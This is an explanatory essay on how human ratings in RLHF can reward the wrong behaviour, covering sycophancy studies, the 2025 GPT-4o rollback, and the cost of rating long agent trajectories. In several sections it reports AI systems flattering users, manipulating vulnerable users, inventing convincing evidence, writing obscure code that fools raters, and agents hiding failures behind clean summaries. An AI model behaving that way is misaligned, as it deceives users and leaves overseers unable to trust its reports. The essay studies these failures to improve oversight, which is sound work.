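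Suppose half of a model's answers are correct, and raters approve 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones, or 60% of all answers. Training could raise overall approval to 66% by making 65% of the answers correct, or by leaving correctness at 50% and making the wrong answers convincing enough that raters approve 52% of them. Both changes earn the same reward, but the second may be easier to learn because the model can use a confident tone on every prompt, whereas it needs different knowledge to answer each one correctly.

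### Sycophancy in chat

Agreeing with the user is an easy way to make a reply look good. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. The assistants praised an argument or poem more if the user claimed to like it or to have written it. When users objected to an answer and asked whether the assistant was sure, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions. When users tentatively suggested a wrong answer, accuracy fell by up to 27%, with the largest drop in Llama 2. Assistants that could name the author of a famous poem often went along with a user who credited it to someone else.

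To see whether raters had encouraged this, the researchers analysed 15,000 of the helpfulness comparisons that Bai and colleagues had collected. GPT-4 labelled each pair on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs, and a statistical model predicted raters' choices from the labels. It was right about 71% of the time on held-out pairs, roughly as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model. Other things being equal, matching the user's views made a reply more likely to win, and this was consistently among the most predictive features. The effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of winning by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

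A harder test compared three replies to each of 266 common misconceptions: a bare correction, a correction with an explanation, and a persuasive endorsement of the mistake. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the endorsement above the bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored the explained correction above the endorsement, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the endorsement higher 45% of the time. Human raters without internet access also tended to choose the explained correction over the endorsement, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder.

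The 95% figure exaggerates how often this would happen in ordinary use. Each endorsement was the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts, while the bare corrections were short texts written by people. But reinforcement learning also selects strongly for high scores, so the test is partly realistic.

Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 replies, the chosen replies agreed with wrong suggestions less often and repeated fewer misattributions. During reinforcement learning, however, biased feedback and repeated misattributions became more common.

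Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, show how the same method can push in either direction. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and sort the possible replies into those that agree and those that correct. Under the exact solution for RLHF with a KL penalty,

new odds of agreeing = old odds × (average of exp(r/β) over agreeing replies) / (average of exp(r/β) over correcting replies)

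with both averages taken over the reference model's replies. If that model agrees 30% of the time, every agreeing reply scores 0.2 points higher than every correction, and β = 0.1, then the trained policy agrees 76% of the time. If the corrections score 0.2 points higher instead, it agrees about 5% of the time. A reference model that is sure of its facts offers some protection. If it agrees only 1% of the time, a gap of 0.2 in favour of agreement raises this to 7%, though a gap of 0.5 would raise it to 60%.

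Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without creating such a gap. Suppose an agreeing reply beats nine out of ten corrections 60% of the time and loses to the tenth 99% of the time. The tenth correction then scores so high that corrections score higher on average than the agreeing reply, and light training reduces agreement. Under heavy optimisation, the few highest-scoring replies matter more than the average.

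Shapira and colleagues then measured how often public reward models favour agreement. For each prompt containing a user's mistake, they had a model write 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies, which they scored with the reward models. The agreeing replies had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring reply from a larger set made the chosen reply more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the others.

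They also suggest that raters who judge replies to their own questions may produce more sycophantic reward models, because a rater who holds the misconception in a question will think a reply that agrees with it is true. They did not test this.

### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, that unintentionally made it sycophantic. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI acknowledged a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it also validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

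The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably made sycophancy worse because users sometimes favour agreeable replies. The company had also seen cases in which ChatGPT's memory of a user increased sycophancy.

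OpenAI's automated tests of behaviour looked good, and so did its A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy and chose to trust the users' positive response. That response was weak evidence because the A/B test relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, which rewarded much the same agreeable behaviour as the new training signal.

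The problem was clear by Sunday 27 April, and late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. It has since promised to test for sycophancy before launch and to let behavioural problems block a release even when A/B tests look good.

OpenAI's account does not isolate the effect of the thumbs-up data from the other changes. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied training on user feedback directly, using simulated users. Their models reliably learned extreme ways to win approval, including manipulation and deception. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and target them while behaving appropriately with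 everyone else.

Even when only 2% of users are vulnerable, the policy can learn to manipulate them, because it can behave differently on different prompts and manipulating one user doesn't lower the reward from another. This behaviour is easy to miss, since a random sample of 100 conversations would include only two with vulnerable users on average. Real users may be harder to manipulate than simulated ones, but the ratings a company sees after release come from real users.

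### How much preference training adds

Two studies from 2026 suggest that blaming sycophancy on preference training, as many researchers do, is too simple. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy after every major training stage of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the results averaged over the three models.

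| Test | Pretrained | After demonstrations | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when the user objects | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Takes the user's side on a matter of opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Flatters or spares the user when giving advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the increase on the second and third tests came from fine-tuning on demonstrations. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of the nine combinations of model and test, where the average increase was 4.2 percentage points. One of the largest later increases came from a further stage with verifiable rewards, which raised OLMo 3's score on opinions from 82% after preference training to 94%.

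These results reduce the blame on preferences but do not remove it. The three models were trained with DPO or a similar method, without a separate reward model, and larger commercial models may behave differently. Demonstrations can also pass on the effects of earlier preference training. OpenAI says existing models wrote some of the demonstrations it uses. If people's ratings had made those models sycophantic, the new model would learn the habit before training on any comparisons of its own.

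The other study, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), looked at the comparisons themselves. The Meta researchers point out that agreement is often right, since a user's claim may be true. They had a language model grade how far each reply agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved it. In Anthropic's comparisons, raters preferred the more agreeable reply 35.5% of the time and the less agreeable one 24.9% of the time, a lead of 10.6 points. In the rest, the two replies tied on agreeableness. The lead was 8.6 points among Chatbot Arena votes and 1.5 points in Community Alignment, a collection from raters in five countries.

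In all three collections, raters often preferred the more agreeable reply when the user was right. The collections differed more when the user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. In those cases, the preferred reply was more agreeable by 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena and by 3.4 points in Anthropic's data, but less agreeable by 2.3 points in Community Alignment. The large gap on Chatbot Arena fits Shapira and colleagues' conjecture, since visitors there judge replies to their own prompts. But Anthropic's raters also judged replies to their own prompts, and the gap in their data was much smaller.

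Training can still turn a small lead in the data into a large one, as it did with the 60% majority. If two replies differed only in agreeableness, training with β = 0.1 would turn odds of 35.5 to 24.9 among Anthropic's raters into about 35 to 1. The actual effect is smaller because real replies differ in many other ways and developers stop training early.

Replacing raters with an AI judge does not remove the problem either. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model turn values such as supportiveness and empathy into grading criteria, then trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on the resulting grades. Models trained with criteria that emphasised a value agreed inappropriately 2.95 percentage points more often than models trained with criteria that played it down. The team had chosen values likely to have this effect; when values were chosen at random, some increased inappropriate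 agreement and others reduced it. Information supplied after training had a larger effect. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points.

### Long passages and programs

An expert can often spot a flattering falsehood quickly, but errors in a long text or a program take time to find. Wen and colleagues tested RLHF in such cases, using tasks where they knew the right answer but the raters did not have time to be sure of it.

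In the first task, the model read a question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens, picked one of two answers and argued for it. Thirty-five raters, most of them teachers, writers, editors or students, had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them. In the second task, the model wrote a Python program to solve an algorithmic problem. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program, and could write tests and run the code. Raters earned more for correct judgements and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

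The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, once with a reward model built for judging such arguments and once with a general one built from Chatbot Arena votes. They didn't have enough human judgements to train a reward model for programs, so a program passed if it solved the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated raters in a pilot study, who had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

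| | Questions, specialised reward model | Questions, general reward model | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in raters' approval | 6.0 points | 9.4 points | 14.3 points |
| Raters' errors, before and after RLHF | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Wrong outputs that raters judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases. Raters did worse than chance when judging the model trained with the specialised reward model. Raters who judged programs spent slightly longer on the trained model's work and wrote slightly more tests for it, so they were not putting in less effort.

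Before RLHF, the models also invented evidence, but often badly, and they sometimes switched from defending one answer to defending the other. After RLHF, their arguments were consistent and their invented quotations and statistics were more convincing. Their programs became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, so raters relied on their own tests. Wrong programs from the original model usually failed the first test, while those from the trained model could pass all of them. One passed every test its rater wrote but only 27% of the full set. The original model's wrong program for the same problem passed 58%, and its error was easy to spot.

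*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, a re-examination by Lukas Fluri, Aaryan Chandna and Micah Carroll published in ICLR Blogposts, questions how far this result applies to ordinary RLHF. It found that the reward models in the question-answering task had never seen the passages. The policy saw only about the first 482 tokens, which in about 86 to 88% of cases was too little to determine the answer. With so little information about correctness, training could improve almost nothing except persuasiveness. Some of the programming prompts were also cut short, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

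The critics repeated the training with the general reward model, but gave both models the whole passage. They also switched to a newer Llama model and let it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they cut the passage again but kept the newer model, accuracy remained low, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the other two experiments or the study with human raters.

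Wen's team replied in the LessWrong version of the critique, *Do Language Models Really Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They said that training software commonly cuts long inputs and that smaller companies may have no choice. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who have no time to check a long source.

The critique undermines the claim that a standard set-up produces this effect by default. But the human raters did have the passage, and they still accepted far more wrong answers from the trained model. The two sets of results are also consistent, because training improved correctness when the reward model could compare the answer with the passage and improved persuasion when it could not. How much a typical developer's raters and reward models can check therefore matters more than whether the method is called RLHF.

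### When the agent produces the evidence

An agent can affect what the rater sees as well as what the rater thinks of it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* describes an example from Christiano and colleagues' early work on simulated robots. A robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Raters watching from that angle rewarded it. The researchers solved this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene as visual cues. OpenAI warned, in a passage quoted in The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer* (2017), that the algorithm was "only as good as the human evaluator's intuition about what behaviors look correct".

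When a chatbot makes a false statement, the rater can read it in the reply. But a software agent can change its rating without changing the work, by choosing which commands print their errors, which files to open on screen and what to include in its final report.

Lang and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse RLHF under partial observation, where raters see only part of what happened. They identify two failures. In *deceptive inflation*, the agent makes its results look better than they are. In *overjustification*, it spends effort on looking good at the expense of the task. Some simple accounting shows why these are the two ways to go wrong:

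average rating = real success rate + failures rated as successes − successes rated as failures

If training raises an agent's ratings but not its actual success rate, raters are either mistaking more failures for successes or recognizing more of the successes. The table gives invented figures for four agents.

| Agent | Real success | Failures rated as successes | Successes rated as failures | Average rating |
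|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports its failures openly | 0.60 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Shows only a clean summary | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Works well but explains little | 0.70 | 0 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Spends time documenting every step | 0.65 | 0 | 0 | 0.65 |

The first two agents fail equally often. Raters approve half of the second agent's failures because the summary doesn't mention them, and its rating rises to 0.8. If a policy starts out using both styles equally often and is trained with these ratings as the reward and β = 0.1, the ideal trained policy writes the clean summary 88% of the time. If raters still approved half of its failures, the second agent could succeed only 20% of the time and still match the first agent's rating of 0.6.

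The last two agents illustrate overjustification. Raters doubt a fifth of the third agent's successes because it explains so little. The fourth agent documents everything and gets a higher rating, although it completes less of the work. Some documentation is useful in itself, so the loss occurs only when the agent writes more than the user needs.

Neither failure requires the agent to intend anything. The simulated hand had no representation of a camera or a viewer. It moved in various ways, raters preferred the clips in which it seemed to hold the object, and training made those movements more common.

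A sceptical rater who knew that 40% of clean summaries conceal a failure could remove their advantage by giving them 0.6 on average, no more than the open agent gets. But the rater would need to know the agent's real failure rate, which the rating was supposed to measure and which changes during training.

### When the effects come later

A rater who sees everything an agent did may still have to judge the work before its consequences are known. If an agent deletes backup files that appear unused, the server has more free space and the task looks finished, but no one discovers the mistake until someone needs a backup.

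Suppose a quick repair always works on the day but breaks within a month in 30% of cases, while a careful repair works 95% of the time and never breaks later. The quick repair scores higher if raters judge the work immediately (1.00 to 0.95), but the careful one scores higher if they judge it a month later (0.95 to 0.70). Training on immediate ratings would teach the agent to make the quick repair, because the raters would not see the later failures.

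OpenAI gave a similar explanation for the GPT-4o episode. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

Waiting for real consequences would slow training, and many of them would never reach the rater. *RLHS* (Liang et al., 2025) instead shows raters a simulation of what happens next before asking for a rating. Liang and colleagues tested this on three tasks in which a model acts as a consultant, with both simulated and human evaluators. Compared with standard RLHF on immediate feedback, the method significantly improved how well users' choices turned out, and users remained highly satisfied. There was also some evidence that the improvement carried over to other tasks.

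Liang and colleagues caution that a simple simulation may miss causes and effects in a long process with many stages, which describes much of what agents do. A rough simulation can still be useful. In the example of the two repairs, raters would prefer the careful repair if the simulation predicted more than a sixth of the later breakages. But a policy trained this way could learn to cause the kinds of trouble that the simulation doesn't predict.

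### Helping raters to check

Much of this evidence comes from raters working alone, often with little time, but developers can help them. For example, a language model can write a critique that points to a possible flaw. Checking whether line 40 of a program mishandles an empty list is much easier than searching the whole program for errors. Other methods split a task into smaller parts, generate test cases, or have two models argue for opposite answers. Wen and colleagues list these approaches and note that most studies of them had not tested subtle, misleading errors. Such errors are hard for these methods to handle because a critic trained on people's approval may also learn to raise objections that merely sound convincing.

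In Sharma and colleagues' test, a response that corrected a misconception usually beat one that endorsed it if the correction came with an explanation, though much less reliably on the hardest misconceptions.

Citing a source lets a rater check a quotation instead of reading a whole document. A program can catch invented quotations by searching for them in the source. Selective quotations are harder to catch because every quoted word is real. Wen and colleagues' models produced both kinds, and raters struggled with the selective ones even when they checked them against the text.

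Raters in Wen and colleagues' study could run the model's code, which gave them evidence that didn't depend on its explanation, but they still misjudged 45.7% of the programs it wrote after RLHF. The raters' tests were few and simple, much like the ones used as the reward in training. When the researchers instead trained models directly on correctness, which for programs meant passing the full set of about 34 tests, correctness improved and the remaining wrong outputs misled raters far less often. However, a policy may also learn to exploit an automatic scorer.

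For agents, the equivalent is to show raters the result itself, such as the changed database record instead of the agent's report about it, or a second camera angle on the hand. The Register's article mentions another possibility from 2017, which is to let people point to the parts of the screen that show good behaviour. Each judgement would then provide more information than a choice between two clips.

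When raters are given extra information to help them judge, the reward model needs it too. Raters who have read the passage will judge arguments better, but a reward model given just the argument can learn only which kinds of argument tend to be right. During training, it will score thousands of new arguments without a passage to check them against. In the critics' experiment, the rise to 72% accuracy came largely from giving the passage to the reward model and the policy.

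Better judgement of the same replies would also reduce sycophancy. Sharma and colleagues had a deliberately sycophantic model write 4,096 replies to each misconception and used a reward model to pick one. For the hardest misconceptions, the reply chosen by Claude 2's reward model was sycophantic about 75% of the time. An ideal judge that always preferred the truth reduced this to about 25%, the cases in which none of the 4,096 replies corrected the user. Adding a request for truthful answers to the text that the reward model reads also reduced sycophancy, but by much less.

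Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. They calculate the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing sycophancy, so that the reward's other effects change as little as possible. This method requires a reliable detector of such agreement, and the policy may learn to express agreement in ways the detector misses. Wen and colleagues tried a different kind of detector, based on a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at recognising a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it did little better than chance on their own models.

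Inspecting a sample of an agent's work in full could discourage concealment, but only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough. Suppose a success earns 1 point, an admitted failure earns 0, and a hidden failure earns 1 unless an inspector finds it. If inspectors find a share q of hidden failures, the penalty for each must exceed (1 − q)/q points for admitting a failure to score higher on average than hiding it. The threshold is 1 point if they find half of the failures and 9 points if they find a tenth. A penalty of 9 points would also fall on agents that had overlooked a failure, and could teach them to report doubts about work that was fine. The penalty could be smaller if inspectors found more of the failures, but fully inspecting a long task takes far longer than reading its summary.

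## How little one rating says about a long sequence of actions

Inspecting all of an agent's work would expose hidden failures. But even if raters did this without error and always chose the better of two attempts, their choice would contain very little information about any single action.

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A rater's choice between two attempts carries at most one bit, whether each attempt is a paragraph or a trajectory of 500 tool calls. A predictable choice carries less. If a reward model already gives one attempt a 90% chance of winning, the rater's choice adds only 0.47 bits on average. Identifying the one action out of 500 that ruined a task takes about 9 bits, and marking each action as good or bad can take up to 500 bits. A ranking of nine attempts, the most that InstructGPT's raters handled at once,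 carries up to 18 bits, but the rater must read nine trajectories to produce it.

### Finding the step that mattered

A developer has to combine many such choices to work out which steps caused a good or bad result. This problem is called credit assignment, and in a simple model it grows with the length of the task.

Suppose a task has T steps, and its result is the total of what each step adds. Part of what each step adds is luck, such as whether a search returns a useful page. This luck is independent across steps and has a standard deviation of s at each one. At one step, the agent can read an error message or ignore it, and reading it raises the total by d on average. A rater compares a run in which the agent read the message with one in which it ignored it, and picks the run with the higher total.

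The difference between the two totals is d on average, but it also contains the luck from 2T steps. Independent luck partly cancels out, so its standard deviation is s · √(2T) and not s · 2T. If the luck follows a bell curve and d is small by comparison, the run with the better step wins with probability

P ≈ 1/2 + 0.4 · d / (s · √(2T))

After n comparisons, chance typically moves the share of wins by about 1/(2√n). For the better step's advantage to be twice that size, the developer needs

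n ≈ 1 / (P − 1/2)² ≈ 12.5 · T · (s/d)²

comparisons. The table shows the results when the better step is worth one standard deviation of luck (d = s).

| Steps in the task | How often the run with the better step wins | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 62% | about 63 |
| 50 | 54% | about 625 |
| 500 | 51.3% | about 6,250 |

Detecting the same effect takes 100 times as many comparisons with 500 steps as with 5. The same 6,250 comparisons also provide evidence about the other 499 steps, if the agent varies them independently. But when a developer tests 500 steps at once, about 20 steps that make no difference will pass this threshold by chance.

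The same noise affects reinforcement learning, even though it does not run such tests. In its simplest form, reinforcement learning makes every action in a winning run more likely, including the mistakes. It relies on those mistakes also appearing in enough losing runs to cancel the increase.

Real tasks break the model's assumptions, sometimes in ways that reduce the number of comparisons needed. If the agent makes the same kind of choice k times in a run, the effects add up to k · d and the number of comparisons needed falls by a factor of k². In a 500-step run, a habit that appears 22 times is about as easy to detect as a single choice in a one-step task. An agent can therefore learn to read error messages from ratings of whole trajectories much more easily than it can learn to leave one particular file alone. A few comparisons may also be enough if one action, such as deleting a customer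 database, outweighs everything else.

The problem is also harder when luck is not independent across steps, as when the agent misreads the request at the start and the misreading affects everything that follows. In the extreme case, where the misreading pushes every step in the same direction by the same amount, the number of comparisons needed grows with T² instead of T. Many results are also not sums over the steps. If a task succeeds only when every step does, and each step works 99% of the time, a 5-step task succeeds 95% of the time and a 500-step task 0.7% of the time. In almost 99% of pairs of 500-step runs, both attempts fail, and a rater who cares only about success has no reason to prefer one.

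### What it costs to review an agent's work

Each comparison also takes more time when the task is longer. If each judgement takes two minutes, 10,000 of them take about 333 hours, or two months of full-time work for one person. If each takes two hours, the total is 20,000 hours, or a year's work for ten people.

Published review times mostly fall between those two figures. In *Beyond Final Answers* (2026), which examined teams of agents doing industrial tasks, reviewers spent about 8 to 12 minutes on each trajectory. In *Counsel* (2026), raters checked errors that an AI judge had already flagged. They averaged about 20 minutes per trajectory on τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and 30 minutes on DA-Code, a test of data analysis. Comparing two trajectories could take twice as long.

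Comparing two attempts at one of the longest tasks can realistically take a rater two hours. In *KLong*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to reproduce research papers, and at one stage of training the agent averaged 733 turns per task. A rater who spent five seconds on each turn would need about an hour to review each attempt, or two hours per comparison.

Finding the cause of a failure takes more work than judging the result. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three raters each spent between 23 and 31 hours looking for the decisive mistake in failed runs by teams of agents. When an agent had searched the web without success, the raters had to visit the same sites to see whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. They were still uncertain about 15 to 30% of their answers. *Failure as a Process* (2026) covers 1,794 trajectories of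 programming agents, with more than 63,000 steps. The researchers considered labelling by hand alone too expensive, so Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and people reviewed the trajectories and made the final decisions.

People agree well on whether an agent finished its task. In *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026), pairs of graduate students in AI agreed on this for 89 to 99% of trajectories from three agents that operate computers. People can agree much less about what went wrong. For *AlphaDiana* (2026), two people judged whether particular kinds of error occurred in a trajectory and agreed 86.8% of the time, but one answer was so much more common that chance alone would have produced about 75% agreement. Cohen's kappa corrects for this, with 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.47 for these errors and between 0.77 and 0.88 for the judgements about finished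 tasks.

Some projects report high agreement on details too. Three raters for *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reached a kappa of 0.91 on which step caused a failure in τ²-Bench, a successor to τ-bench. In *Failure as a Process*, kappa ranged from 0.78 to 0.94 across the main labels. But raters in both projects had help from labels drafted by language models. Raters who start from the same draft may repeat its mistakes, so the figures probably overstate how well they would agree unaided.

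### Robots and games that learned from short clips

Christiano and colleagues trained agents over millions of steps from human choices, and avoided this problem by having raters compare short clips instead of whole episodes. Each clip lasted one or two seconds and covered 25 steps of an Atari game, or 15 to 60 steps of a simulated robot's movement. Raters usually chose within three to five seconds.

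On eight simulated robot tasks, 700 choices between clips were enough to nearly match training on the tasks' true reward. When a program that always preferred the clip with more true reward made 1,400 choices instead, agents did slightly better than with the true reward. The researchers suggest that the learned reward also credited behaviour that typically comes just before a reward, which would have made it easier to work out which actions led to reward.

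Agents were trained on seven Atari games, using 5,500 human choices between short clips for each game. They learned a good deal on most of the games. On Enduro, a racing game, training on human choices worked better than training a comparable algorithm on the game's own score, because raters rewarded any progress towards passing a car. On Qbert, the agent never completed the first level, perhaps because short clips of that game are confusing.

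The reward model gave every step a score, and the Bradley-Terry formula predicted each choice from the clips' total scores. The model therefore had to divide credit for each human choice among at most about 60 steps. The agent then received a reward at every step of play, and ordinary reinforcement learning handled consequences beyond the clip.

Such short clips were enough because raters could see progress in them. The researchers told raters to prefer, for example, the robot whose centre moved further to the right, and to ignore how a player got into its current situation. The original robot tasks also penalised large turning forces in the joints, but the researchers removed this penalty because raters could not see the forces.

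Longer clips provided more information per clip but less per frame. Raters needed a moment to understand even a short clip, and after that their judging time rose steadily with clip length. The researchers chose the shortest length at which this steady rise had begun. Earlier work by Akrour and colleagues had asked people to compare whole trajectories. The 2017 team collected about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

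OpenAI said the backflip took about 900 bits of human feedback, one for each choice. A person spent less than an hour making those choices, and the rest of the training came from about 70 hours of the robot's experience in simulation. The method didn't require returning the simulator to a chosen moment, so the two clips in a pair usually began in different situations. However, the agent needed a lot of cheap practice in which it could start again after failing. For an Atari game, the researchers estimated costs of about $25 for computing and $36 for human labour at the US minimum wage.

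Office work is much less suited to this method. A few seconds of an agent's activity rarely show whether the task is going well. Opening a spreadsheet, for example, may be essential or pointless depending on what the agent does with it 200 steps later. An agent also can't start over once it has emailed the wrong customers.

### A browsing agent rated on its answers

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) describes a system closer to today's agents, a version of GPT-3 trained to answer questions with a text-based browser. The model could search, follow links, scroll and quote passages, taking up to 100 actions before it wrote an answer. Raters compared two finished answers, each shown with its quoted references, so the reward came only at the end.

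Even without the browsing history, a comparison took about ten minutes, so the project's 21,500 comparisons took about 3,600 hours. Raters agreed with each other 73% of the time.

The best version of WebGPT generated 64 answers to each question and returned the one its reward model scored highest. Raters preferred this answer to one written by a person using the same browser 56% of the time, and to the top-voted Reddit answer 69% of the time.

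The model learned to browse from human demonstrations, not ratings. Pretrained GPT-3 didn't know the browser's commands, so the researchers first trained it on about 6,000 demonstrations. Raters preferred the model with reinforcement learning to the demonstration-only model 58% of the time. Picking the best of 64 answers from the demonstration-only model did better, at 68%, and combining the two methods added little. Picking the best answer may have worked better partly because choosing among finished answers avoids credit assignment. Nakano and colleagues suggest other explanations, including that 64 attempts let the model visit many more websites and that reinforcement learning over-optimised the reward model more easily.

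They also made credit assignment easier. Writing the answer explained slightly more of the variation in reward than browsing did, although it took far fewer steps. After each episode, they therefore had the model answer the same question 15 more times using the same references. Any difference in score between those answers came from the writing, not the browsing. This roughly doubled the efficiency of training.

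Raters also marked how well the references supported each claim, but training the reward model to predict some of this extra information did not make it significantly more accurate. More detailed ratings therefore don't always help, although these details were about the answer, not the searches and clicks that led to it.

WebGPT could read pages but not edit them or fill in forms, so its answer and references contained most of what mattered about an episode. When an agent changes files or accounts, a final rating has to cover those changes too.

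### Credit for single steps

Developers can also ask raters to judge single steps. Lightman and colleagues made an early case for this approach in *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023). According to Tang, Li and colleagues' *Rewarding Beliefs, Not Actions* (2026), that work helped show that checking intermediate steps can substantially improve reasoning. Separate ratings of 500 steps can provide up to 500 bits, and the rating of one step need not depend on luck in the other 499.

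A line in a proof can be checked against the earlier lines, but the value of a tool call often depends on what happens later. An agent that books the cheapest flight stays within budget, but the flight may land after the meeting it was for. Tang and colleagues add that step-by-step labels are expensive and often unavailable for open-ended tasks.

A learned critic is a network that predicts, at each point in a trajectory, how well the task will turn out. It needs only final results for training, and each action gets credit for the change in the prediction. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) adds a critic that predicts the probability of success. For example, suppose an agent has to book a refundable hotel room. The critic predicts 0.6 at the start, 0.8 once the agent has found a suitable room, and 0.3 after it pays for a non-refundable rate. The agent then sends the user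 a confirmation, and the task counts as a failure. The search gets +0.2, the payment −0.5 and the confirmation −0.3. These add up to −0.6, the difference between the actual result of 0 and the initial prediction. The harmless confirmation gets some of the blame because the critic still predicted a 0.3 chance of success after the payment, when the task had already failed.

To allow for effects that the critic notices late, developers also count later changes towards an action's credit:

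credit = (p₁ − p₀) + λ · (p₂ − p₁) + λ² · (p₃ − p₂) + …

Here p₀ is the prediction before the action, p₁ the prediction after it, and so on, and λ is between 0 and 1. With λ = 0, each action's score is only the immediate change in the prediction. With λ = 1, the search for a room scores −0.6, even though it was a good step, because its score also includes all the later changes.

A critic can assign credit because it learns from many trajectories. If most runs with a non-refundable payment fail, it learns to predict a lower chance of success after such a payment. But it has to learn such patterns from the same sparse results. Liu and colleagues tested ordinary critics on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. From the same point in a task, they tried several actions, continued each one several times, and compared the average results with the critic's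 ranking. The ranking was less accurate earlier in the task, and far from the end it was close to chance. Their own method gives the success prediction less weight when it is unreliable. It improved success rates in most settings, by up to 4.1 percentage points.

Tang and colleagues get step-level feedback from the environment. Their agent writes down what it believes before each action, for instance that a key is in a box, and loses reward if it then opens the box and finds it empty. The method also compares each action only with others taken when the agent held the same beliefs. A model with 1.5 billion parameters trained this way succeeded on 93.2% of ALFWorld tasks, 20.4 percentage points more than with ordinary GRPO, which gives every step in a run the same credit. It matched GRPO's final performance with less than half the training. However, the developer has to list the relevant facts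 in advance, and a program has to be able to check them.

People can also correct an agent during a task. If a user stops a programming agent at step 40 because it is editing the wrong file, the correction identifies the faulty step and suggests a better one, which provides far more information than one bit. But this requires someone to watch the agent work. Christiano and colleagues described earlier systems that learned only during episodes in which a person gave feedback, and considered this infeasible for Atari games, which take thousands of hours of practice. Users who already supervise an agent at work could provide corrections with little extra effort. However, they would correct only the mistakes they notice, so a developer could not assume that the remaining steps were right.

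### When the final result is enough

Pu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Explore More, Drift Less*, argue that an agent can learn long tasks from final results alone if it gets enough attempts. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 90 tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps in which an agent writes and runs code over dozens of turns. An attempt earned 1 if it passed every automatic test at the end and 0 otherwise.

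They used a form of GRPO, which compares attempts at the same task, so a group of attempts is informative only if it contains both successes and failures. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that a group of n is informative is

1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ

If a model succeeds at a task 5% of the time, the chance of at least one success is 34% with 8 attempts and 81% with 32. Pu and colleagues used groups of 32 attempts, for a total of 2,880 per training step. After 90 steps, the model completed 83% of the standard test tasks, up from 32% before training.

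Groups of 8 lowered the result by 16.4 points, although that version also had only a quarter as many attempts in total. Giving partial credit for passing some tests lowered the result by 1.8 points. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller difference may be due to chance. They also did not add a learned critic to their set-up, and doing so might have produced the same result with fewer attempts.

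These findings are compatible with the gains from step-level credit. The run used about 259,000 attempts, enough to average out much of the noise in the final results. A program can score that many, but raters who spent 20 minutes on each would need about 86,000 hours. Final results alone can be enough when scoring takes little time or money, the agent can retry the same task many times, and it sometimes succeeds. Step-level credit is more valuable when attempts or ratings are scarce, as they are when people judge the results.

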